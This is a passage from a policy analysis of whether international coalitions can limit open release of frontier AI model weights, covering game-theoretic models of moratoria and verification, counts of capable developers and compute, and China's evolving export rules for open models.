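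Open release resembles this case because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. It is less "free" because someone has to pay for the training first, but publishing a finished model costs almost nothing. As more actors have a finished model to publish, it becomes more likely that the most eager one has misjudged the danger.

He proposes a vote in which raising the level would need three quarters of the votes and lowering it would need only a quarter. Under his assumptions, this rule produces the level with the smallest total loss. He admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, as there are few precedents for binding international votes. Open weights pose a further problem, because no vote can lower the level after publication. A coalition could still use the rule among its members to decide when to allow a release, but it would not stop a free driver that had not agreed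 to accept the result.

A free driver may also be right. Weitzman notes that society as a whole might be better off at the most eager country's level than at zero, even if some countries are not. This could be true of AI if, as Commey argues, withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one, but a small hospital's security team often cannot.

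In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute after 1.05 years on average and an ordinary defender after 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker has a 61 percent chance of having one and the defender a 50 percent chance. An immediate release raises both to 100 percent, so it adds more for the defender. But it adds the most for opportunists, who have hardly any substitutes, and Commey's calculation also has to include the harm they do and the permanence of the release. Each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to publication with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions. The baseline figures are illustrations rather than measurements, so they are not a basis for choosing a policy for a real model.

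An actor that sincerely expects its release to help defenders does not believe it will destroy the shared benefit of 10. Evidence about who has substitutes might change its mind or the coalition's.

### Why restraint can raise the reward for releasing

Sandler (2016), in *Strategic Aspects of Difficult Global Challenges*, finds that when only some countries cooperate, outsiders can sometimes "completely annihilate" what the cooperators gain. In climate policy, for example, when members of an agreement burn less fuel, its price falls and outsiders burn more. The Independent Institute, reviewing one of Sandler's books, mentions the control of terrorist groups, where a single cheater might defeat everyone else's efforts.

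Sandler is also less optimistic about weakest-link goods when countries differ in wealth, because each may wait for another to help the poorest. This could apply to AI because guarding a model's weights against theft is expensive, even though holding back the model is not. A member with a strong model and poor security could be the weakest link even if it intends to keep the agreement.

When other developers hold back, their restraint can create a holdout's gain from releasing. Suppose A earns 4 from publishing while B and C publish similar models, and would get 7 under a universal limit. A would prefer the limit to today's market. But once B and C hold back, A's model would be the only one of its kind and might earn 12. The designer of an agreement should therefore estimate the gain from releasing in the market that the agreement would create.

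If B and C react by publishing too, A's gain falls back to 4. A then gets 12 only for the fraction t of the period before they react, so A does better by releasing if 12t + 4(1 − t) is more than 7, or t is above three eighths. Releasing is therefore less attractive when the coalition can respond quickly. In this example the response is also credible, because B and C are better off publishing than continuing a restraint that no longer works.

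A company with a scarce model can also charge for access, so scarcity does not always favour publication. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes the choice as one between faster technological growth and immediate returns. It compares major releases and finds that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best existing open one, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. A coalition that stops its members from publishing leaves a holdout further ahead of the best open model, which by this evidence makes the holdout more likely to sell access than to publish. The data predate the Chinese releases of 2026 and show only a correlation.

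Publishing a model makes more sense for a holdout that earns money in other ways or cannot serve enough customers itself. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that companies can choose openness to compete, by cutting costs or entering markets where buyers care about price. A company short of chips, for example, may reach more users if they run the model on their own hardware. A state that wants its industry to adopt AI quickly may prefer publication even if the developer would rather charge for access. The coalition therefore needs to ask why a particular holdout would give its model away instead of selling it.

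### Would a moratorium between two states survive a third?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work. In the paper's model, each state decides once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses puts safety first but can still reach superintelligence before the other. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the system and ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, and when W = 1 the winner takes everything.

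Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's odds by a factor e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. The model then gives two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, the state pauses too when C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.
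- If the rival races, the state still pauses when C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

The table shows how large C has to be in a few cases. In the last two rows the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
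| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | 1.4 |
| Laggard, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so bad that both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each races if it expects the other to. The equal states in the first row are in this world if C is 2, much like the three actors without private gains. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The pair in the last two rows is in this world if C is 2. The leader's pause raises a racing laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so here too one side's restraint rewards the other for not joining it.

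The results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5 percent, the threshold for equal states in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Even 2.9 is low if "catastrophe" means human extinction, so the harder question is whether governments believe the risk is that high. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the new government safety institutes. These show people are worried, but are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it could win.

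The model has only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, but they do not work this out. The effect of a third actor that publishes weights would depend on how capable it is.

Suppose first that it is too far behind to win, and adds the same risk of disaster whatever the two states do. That risk makes pausing and racing equally worse, so the thresholds don't change and the moratorium holds. But publication may also help the laggard catch up. If publication completely closed the gap in the last two rows, both states would face the thresholds in the first row. They would then move from Subversion to Trust if C were 2, making a joint pause possible, but would both race if C were 1.5.

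The moratorium is much harder to sustain if the third actor could win and never pauses. Extending the same contest to three equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, raises the threshold for the other two to pause together from 1.6 to about 7.3, because each one's pause now mostly improves the chances of a state that is still racing.

A model with a single decision cannot show how an outsider becomes a contender over time. An outsider six months behind is not a contender on the day the two states pause, but, as with the freeze, it catches up in six months if it does not slow down. The two states could therefore have good reason to sign the moratorium and, six months later, to leave it, even if neither has changed its view of the risk.

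### Verification keeps members honest with each other

In the Trust world, each side needs to know that the other is really pausing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to another country how the chips are being used. They work out when two rivals would keep an agreement that they can verify. Let the value of keeping it be 1. The agreement is stable if

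U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning an unrestricted race, P(doom) is the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Losing the race and catastrophe both have a value of 0. Fast detection keeps P(W|D) close to one half because the other side resumes racing as soon as it notices the cheating.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 percent, which leaves almost no room for slow detection. With winning still worth 2, raising the risk of catastrophe to 33 percent brings the limit back to about 75 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI. Accounting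 for that preference would make cheating somewhat more tempting than it is in these calculations.

The same condition can show whether a state would join at all. At a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, because racing is worth 1.08. If the risk were 20 percent, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would accept. A laggard could also offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

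Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company's technology is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both companies race regardless of monitoring. If it is high enough, they can sustain a safe pace even when each sees the other's progress only after a long delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain a safe pace only if each detects the other's hidden progress within a maximum delay, because a longer delay lets a company build too large a lead before its rival reacts. With any delay, a race in which neither side slows down also remains stable.

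Verification does little to deter an outsider from openly releasing a model. Everyone can see the release, so there is nothing to detect, and confirming that the members are keeping their word does not reduce the outsider's gain. It may even reassure the outsider that it will have no competition. Verification can still help the members find out whether one of them secretly supplied the chips or the model.

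An outside release can also weaken an agreement that its members verify perfectly. Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperation at 1, which assumes that the agreement delivers what its members want. If a release lowers that value to v, the agreement holds only if cheating is worth less than v. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and a cheater has a 60 percent chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.81, so members keep the agreement while cooperation is worth 1. If a release lowers the value of cooperation to 0.8 and changes nothing else, each member does better by cheating.

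## Count the actors able to release a frontier model

The examples so far have involved one outsider, but a real coalition faces several and cannot deter or pay those it has not identified. Its designer needs a list of every actor that could publish a model above the limit within, say, the next year, either by training one or by obtaining somebody else's weights.

### Finding the developers

To count the models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), Epoch AI first reviewed recent releases from developers known to have enough hardware. It then searched benchmark results for models from lesser-known developers that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold.

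A coalition needs to count actors by both hardware and benchmarks. The hardware list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, but not Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, which have since published some of the strongest open models. Benchmarks would identify those three, but only after they had a model to test.

Satellite images can give earlier warning. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a large site in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment, because the heat a building can shed limits the power its computers can draw. They took moving fans and water vapour as signs that a building was running. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and installation.

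Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site in China has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Their combined computing capacity equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

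A satellite cannot show who is using the chips, however. Horinger probably serves many customers, and a developer with no data centre of its own can rent capacity in several places. A coalition would need cloud companies' customer records to identify the users.

### Chips, power and money

Whether 81,000 H100-equivalents are enough depends on the size of the training run. The figures below assume the chips use 16-bit arithmetic and reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

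| Operations in the run | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 4 days | 6 hours | 3,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 36 days | 3 days | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 1 year | 26 days | 290,000 |

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer with all of Horinger to itself could repeat a training run of that size in about five weeks, but would struggle with one ten times larger.

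The Horinger site in China has about as much capacity as Google's Papillion data centre had in August 2024, when Papillion was the largest in the world with 80,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. Although China's big sites are more than two years behind by this measure, its best open models trail by only a few months. A list of actors based on chip counts alone would therefore leave out capable developers.

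National totals show a similar imbalance. The November edition of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. The gap in production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

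But developers train models, not countries. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its capacity while the United States could not. If six American companies split the 72 percent equally, each would have 12 percent, and a Chinese project with the whole 10 percent would nearly match each of them. Pooling would leave fewer Chinese developers on the list, but the remaining one would be much stronger.

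Power is a smaller obstacle for China, which has plenty of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site currently needs 170 megawatts and has a capital cost of $6.4 billion. By early 2028, the site should have 141,000 H100-equivalents, need 351 megawatts and have cost $13.3 billion. At its present efficiency, the 29,000 H100-equivalents in the table would draw about 60 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, so a coalition could also check with electricity companies.

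Renting those chips for 100 days, or about 70 million chip-hours, would cost $210 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. That covers only the final run, and developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

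### Staff, data and stronger models

Staff and data are harder to count, and they exclude fewer actors. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and credited about 200 people in its technical report. Many companies can hire that many people, but few can find 200 who have already worked on a frontier model.

Newcomers can learn a good deal from published work. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists developers, such as the American institute Ai2, that publish their training data and code along with the weights. Data for newer skills, such as working for hours as an agent, is scarcer. A developer has to generate it by trial and error or distil it from a stronger model.

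Access to such a model therefore belongs on the list of inputs, and it is getting harder to obtain. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long used. However, anyone can still use the best open model as a teacher.

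### Who is on the list in December 2026

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which counts models rather than organisations, identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations as of June 2025. In its wider set of large-scale models, more than half came from the United States and a quarter came from China, whose share was growing. The European Union had 45 and the United Kingdom 41.

To count organisations, a designer can start with Epoch's hardware list and add the developers of strong recent models, which gives 17 organisations. Some are closer to the frontier than others. Microsoft and Nvidia are included mainly for their hardware, and Meituan because of a claim about its training cluster.

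| Country | Developers to watch | Those that publish major open models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Meituan, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai |
| France | Mistral | Mistral |

Twelve of the 17 publish major open models, but not always their best ones. OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss models and Google publishes the Gemma models, but both keep their flagships closed. On Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models as of 1 September, the top four were closed and the next four were open.

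The number of outsiders among the 17 developers depends on who joins. An agreement among American companies leaves nine outside, and one that includes all the American and Chinese developers leaves only Mistral. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, so new developers could appear there. The agreement's designer should revisit the list at least twice a year while the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months.

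### What makes the list longer

How fast the list grows depends on whether the limit stays fixed. Extending current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 200th will be far from the 2030 frontier but will still exceed a limit fixed at 10²⁶ operations.

Training a model of fixed ability also gets cheaper as methods improve. Suppose it costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every eight months. The cost falls to about $350 million after one year, $125 million after two and $44 million after three. A developer with a fixed budget of $200 million joins the list after about 19 months, and distillation can shorten that time.

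Renting chips adds developers that own little hardware to the count. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips overseas that they are not allowed to buy, and that a US agency began to map the practice after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The 10 percent of capacity located in China therefore understates what Chinese developers can use.

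Smuggling widens the difference. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $30,000 each, somewhat more than Horinger has.

Chinese developers may also manage without foreign chips. Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If each accelerator were as fast as an Ascend 910C, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s. Under the table's assumptions, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months.

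#### Training over the internet

Some projects try to train models without a large data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange their results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research let each site run many steps on its own, or compress what the sites send each other, so that an internet connection is fast enough.

In 2024 Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1, or about 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. In 2025 Nous Research began training a model with 40 billion weights and planned to use 20 trillion tokens. Even the full plan would have required only about a twentieth of 10²⁶ operations.

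If such runs grew tenfold every year from the size of INTELLECT-1, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in early 2028. That would matter for a ceiling fixed at that level, though frontier runs would be larger by then.

Improving an existing model is more feasible in the near term because it takes far less computing power. Prime Intellect made its next model, INTELLECT-2, by further training an open Alibaba model on contributors' machines. A coalition that watches only large data centres would miss a project like this.

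#### Stolen weights

A thief can release a model without any of the inputs needed to train it. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights for anyone to download. The list should therefore include every place that stores strong weights, even if the company does not intend to publish them.

The size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying them takes two weeks, which leaves far more time to notice the theft.

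### What makes the list shorter

Rising costs at the frontier reduce the number of developers on the list only if the limit rises too. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If the cost of a frontier model tripled each year, it would rise from $1 billion to $9 billion in two years, and few companies could afford that.

Chip controls are also tightening. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota and that a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that, after a new US rule in November, sellers of Nvidia chips went further and refused to supply smaller cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms.

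These controls may slow developers without reducing the number able to release a frontier model. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. A developer nine months behind still reaches a fixed level of capability, about three months later than one six months behind. Controls would lower the count only if they stopped a developer from reaching that level at all.

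A company that stops publishing its best models is less likely to release a frontier model, but it still can. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 family in 2025 but kept the largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed, and it could publish those weights at any time. Policies also change in the other direction. Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks.

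### From a count to a probability

If each of n actors has probability p of releasing a frontier model in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one release that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, that chance is 23 percent for 5 actors and 64 percent for 20. Over three years, the figures rise to 54 and 95 percent.

The yearly chance that at least one developer openly releases a frontier model is 58 percent for all 17 developers in the table and 37 percent for the nine outside an American agreement. To keep that chance below 10 percent with 20 actors, a coalition would have to reduce each actor's yearly probability to about half a percent.

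A single value of p hides large differences between actors. If each actor has its own probability, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose there are 18 outsiders. Three habitually publish and have a 60 percent probability each, five have 10 percent, and ten have 1 percent. The chance of a release is 97 percent. It is still 96 percent if the coalition wins over the ten unlikely releasers, but falls to 47 percent if it wins over the three habitual publishers instead. A coalition should therefore focus first on the few likeliest releasers, even if a longer list of members would look more impressive.

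The formula also assumes that actors decide independently. But developers in one country answer to the same government, which may forbid them all to publish. Suppose the government forbids release in half of all years, and in the other half each of 20 developers has a 10 percent chance of publishing. Each developer's average chance is still 5 percent a year, but the chance of at least one release is 44 percent, compared with 64 percent if they decided independently. The releases are concentrated in the years without a ban, when two are expected instead of one. A change in one government's policy can thus matter more than the number of developers.

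### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors matters even if none of them wants money or prestige. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and anyone can take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value and makes honest errors. The most optimistic member acts, so the group acts too often. These actors share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, unlike Weitzman's free driver, which wants something different from the other countries.

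Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much, because the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the item's value (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Let V be the true value of a release, and let each actor's estimate be V plus an independent error. An actor releases if its estimate is above zero, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The chance that at least one of N actors releases is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, each actor has a 16 percent chance of releasing. The chance that at least one releases is 58 percent with 5 actors and 93 percent with 15.

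A commercial motive makes this worse. If each of the five also gains 0.5 privately from publishing, it releases whenever its estimate is above −0.5, and the chance of at least one release rises from 58 to 84 percent.

The curse is milder when developers share errors. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to be wrong together. If half the variance of the errors is common to everyone, the chance that at least one actor releases the model falls to about 41 percent for 5 actors and 61 percent for 15. If everyone makes the same error, the chance is 16 percent regardless of the number of actors. An evaluation that every developer trusts would reduce the curse by bringing their estimates closer together, but any mistakes in it would affect all of them.

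#### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to share.

The second remedy needs no communication. Each actor asks what the release is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because its own decision matters only in that case. It therefore releases the model only if its estimate exceeds some threshold above zero. When true values and estimation errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a release from 50 to 9 percent. At the higher threshold, a release worth +1 still happens 94 percent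 of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this calculation, because the value of a real decision is rarely a single number.

The third remedy is to let the group decide and to comply even when one disagrees. The actors could follow existing laws, hold a vote or leave the choice to one arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest. With five actors and independent errors, the same model gives these results:

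| Who decides | Release happens if its value is −1 | Release happens if its value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Almost always |
| One chosen member | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five, each with a veto | Almost never | 42% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, because one pessimist can block a release that would help everyone. An agreement that required every member's consent to publish would prevent the release of many useful models. A majority vote does well in both columns.

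National law is a weak substitute for an international vote, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. Scientists have occasionally done better by agreeing among themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. They belonged to a professional community that could reach agreement, and rival AI companies may lack such a community.

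Deciding who gets a vote is also difficult. If only actors able to release may vote, those who thought the technology too dangerous to build have no say, and the result leans towards release. Everyone the release would affect also has a claim to take part. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a country that intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, partly because exclusion gives it a reason to commit to respecting the result. A coalition would then offer a holdout a vote only in return for that commitment.

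*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have more often done good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action helped them.

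The objection is a serious one for open release, because nobody knows in advance whether V is positive or negative. If a release would help defenders more than attackers, having many possible releasers protects the public against excessive caution by any one of them. But published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a developer that wrongly holds back can still publish later, so the case for waiting for a second opinion is stronger than the symmetrical model implies.

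## Judge whether China will keep releasing its strongest models

Six of the twelve developers that publish major open models are Chinese, and all six answer to one government. If each has a 30 percent chance of publishing a model above the limit in a year when Beijing allows it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 88 percent. Persuading three of the six to hold back lowers that chance only to 66 percent, while a 50 percent chance that Beijing forbids such releases lowers it to 44 percent. To get it below 10 percent, a coalition would have to be about 89 percent sure that Beijing will forbid them. The coalition therefore needs to understand the government's intentions even more than any one company's.

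### State support for open source since 2017

The Chinese government backed open source before large language models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, when it meant sharing software and technical advances across industries. Officials now apply it to open weights as well. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, published in December 2025, concluded that state support had played a substantial role in the rise of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue. Cities also compete to reward AI developers, according to an article in Lawfare, which gives the example of Beijing's vouchers for computing power.

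On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending. He called for more open source and promised to provide AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). China also launched the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many analysts see as a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. In a message aimed at developing countries, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Thirteen days later, the state news agency Xinhua similarly described Kimi K3 as affordable technology for less developed nations (Yan, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*).

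This offer makes a sudden reversal embarrassing, because foreign companies and research institutes now build on Chinese models. But Xi promised openness in general, which a developer can provide without publishing its best model. A cheap online service or a smaller open model would serve most users in a developing country well, and Beijing could give partner governments the weights of stronger models without publishing them.

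### What the government and the companies gain

DeepSeek's releases showed that China was not as far behind as foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed. Webster adds that Alibaba's Qwen models have brought Chinese technology into products around the world, and that Qwen users may then buy Chinese cloud services.

Open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the US Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to two of Anthropic's models. Foreign customers had just seen that a government could withdraw a closed model overnight, which it cannot do with weights they have already downloaded.

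A celebrated release attracts investors and staff to a start-up. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October. Publishing weights also eases a developer's chip shortage, because when users run the model on other hardware, the developer can use more of its own chips to train the next one.

Chinese companies' reasons for openly releasing their strongest models may weaken before the government's do. If chips become easier to get, a developer can earn more by serving customers itself, and one that is already well known needs less publicity. Open releases would still increase Beijing's influence abroad and lower American companies' profits. The government might then have to encourage companies to keep publishing, so a coalition can't assume that the pressure for openness always comes from the companies.

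### Two readings of Beijing's policy

One reading is that open release is part of China's national strategy, so China won't accept any limit on it. The speech, the new organisation and the steady flow of releases all support this.

Webster reads the same speech differently and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance development and security. The first of Xi's four points about international AI development was about openness, but the second called for awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. In 2014 he had called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on both. The government can stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so it must not have seen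 an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 when it allowed their release.

Those releases fit both readings, which differ only on what Beijing would do with a model dangerous enough to force a choice. Webster's reading is also hard to refute, because one can explain any release afterwards by saying Beijing found the risk acceptable. It becomes testable once someone names in advance the kind of model whose release Beijing would block.

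Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, came close to doing so on 8 July, when he told Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, that China might find models with the cyber and biological risks of Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, especially openly. About seven weeks later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have crossed the Mythos threshold in hacking, and Beijing did not prevent it. If Beijing has a limit on the hacking ability of released models, it was above Mythos's level in August. This is the best evidence for the first reading, though it does not cover the biological risks that Witzke also named.

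### The draft export rule of October 2026

Officials were already considering limits before the speech. On 8 July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a milder version, in which foreigners could no longer download the weights but could still use the models as a service. In practice the two options would be almost the same, because weights that anyone in China can download would reach other countries within minutes.

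The rule that followed was much gentler. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV gave the thresholds for large models as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or capability among the top ten in the world (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

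Open release gets favourable treatment, however. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said open-sourcing a listed AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which in most cases the ministry would grant as soon as the company applied (CCTV News, 2026, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*). Online access through apps, websites and programming interfaces would need no licence, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

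Announcement No. 48 by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, already requires a company to register before it exports a listed technology, and this requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The registration covers the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, which suits a sale better than a publication with no particular recipient. The CCTV-affiliated account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not adopted a final catalogue by early December.

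In July the government considered a ban, and in October it proposed near-automatic permission, which favours the first reading. But the proposal would also give the government a convenient way to stop releases, because it could review every strong model before publication simply by replacing the automatic licence with case-by-case approval. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow of models, though it is not doing so. The Jamestown Foundation expects stricter treatment for some models than for others in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

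The draft is least clear about the models that matter most to a coalition. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general model can do both. The ministries could class it either as a general model, which would get its developer a licence almost at once, or as a malicious-code tool, which nobody may export. Their first decision on such a model will be better evidence of Beijing's policy than another speech.

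Beijing may have motives besides safety for a stricter rule. According to OODA Loop, the July consultations were also about keeping Chinese technology and start-ups out of Western hands. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that the authorities were investigating Manus, a start-up connected to Meta, over its efforts to leave the country. If Chinese models overtook American ones, Beijing would have more reason to keep the weights in China. That would help a coalition that limits release, but not one that limits deployment, because Chinese companies could still sell access worldwide.

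### What Chinese companies have held back

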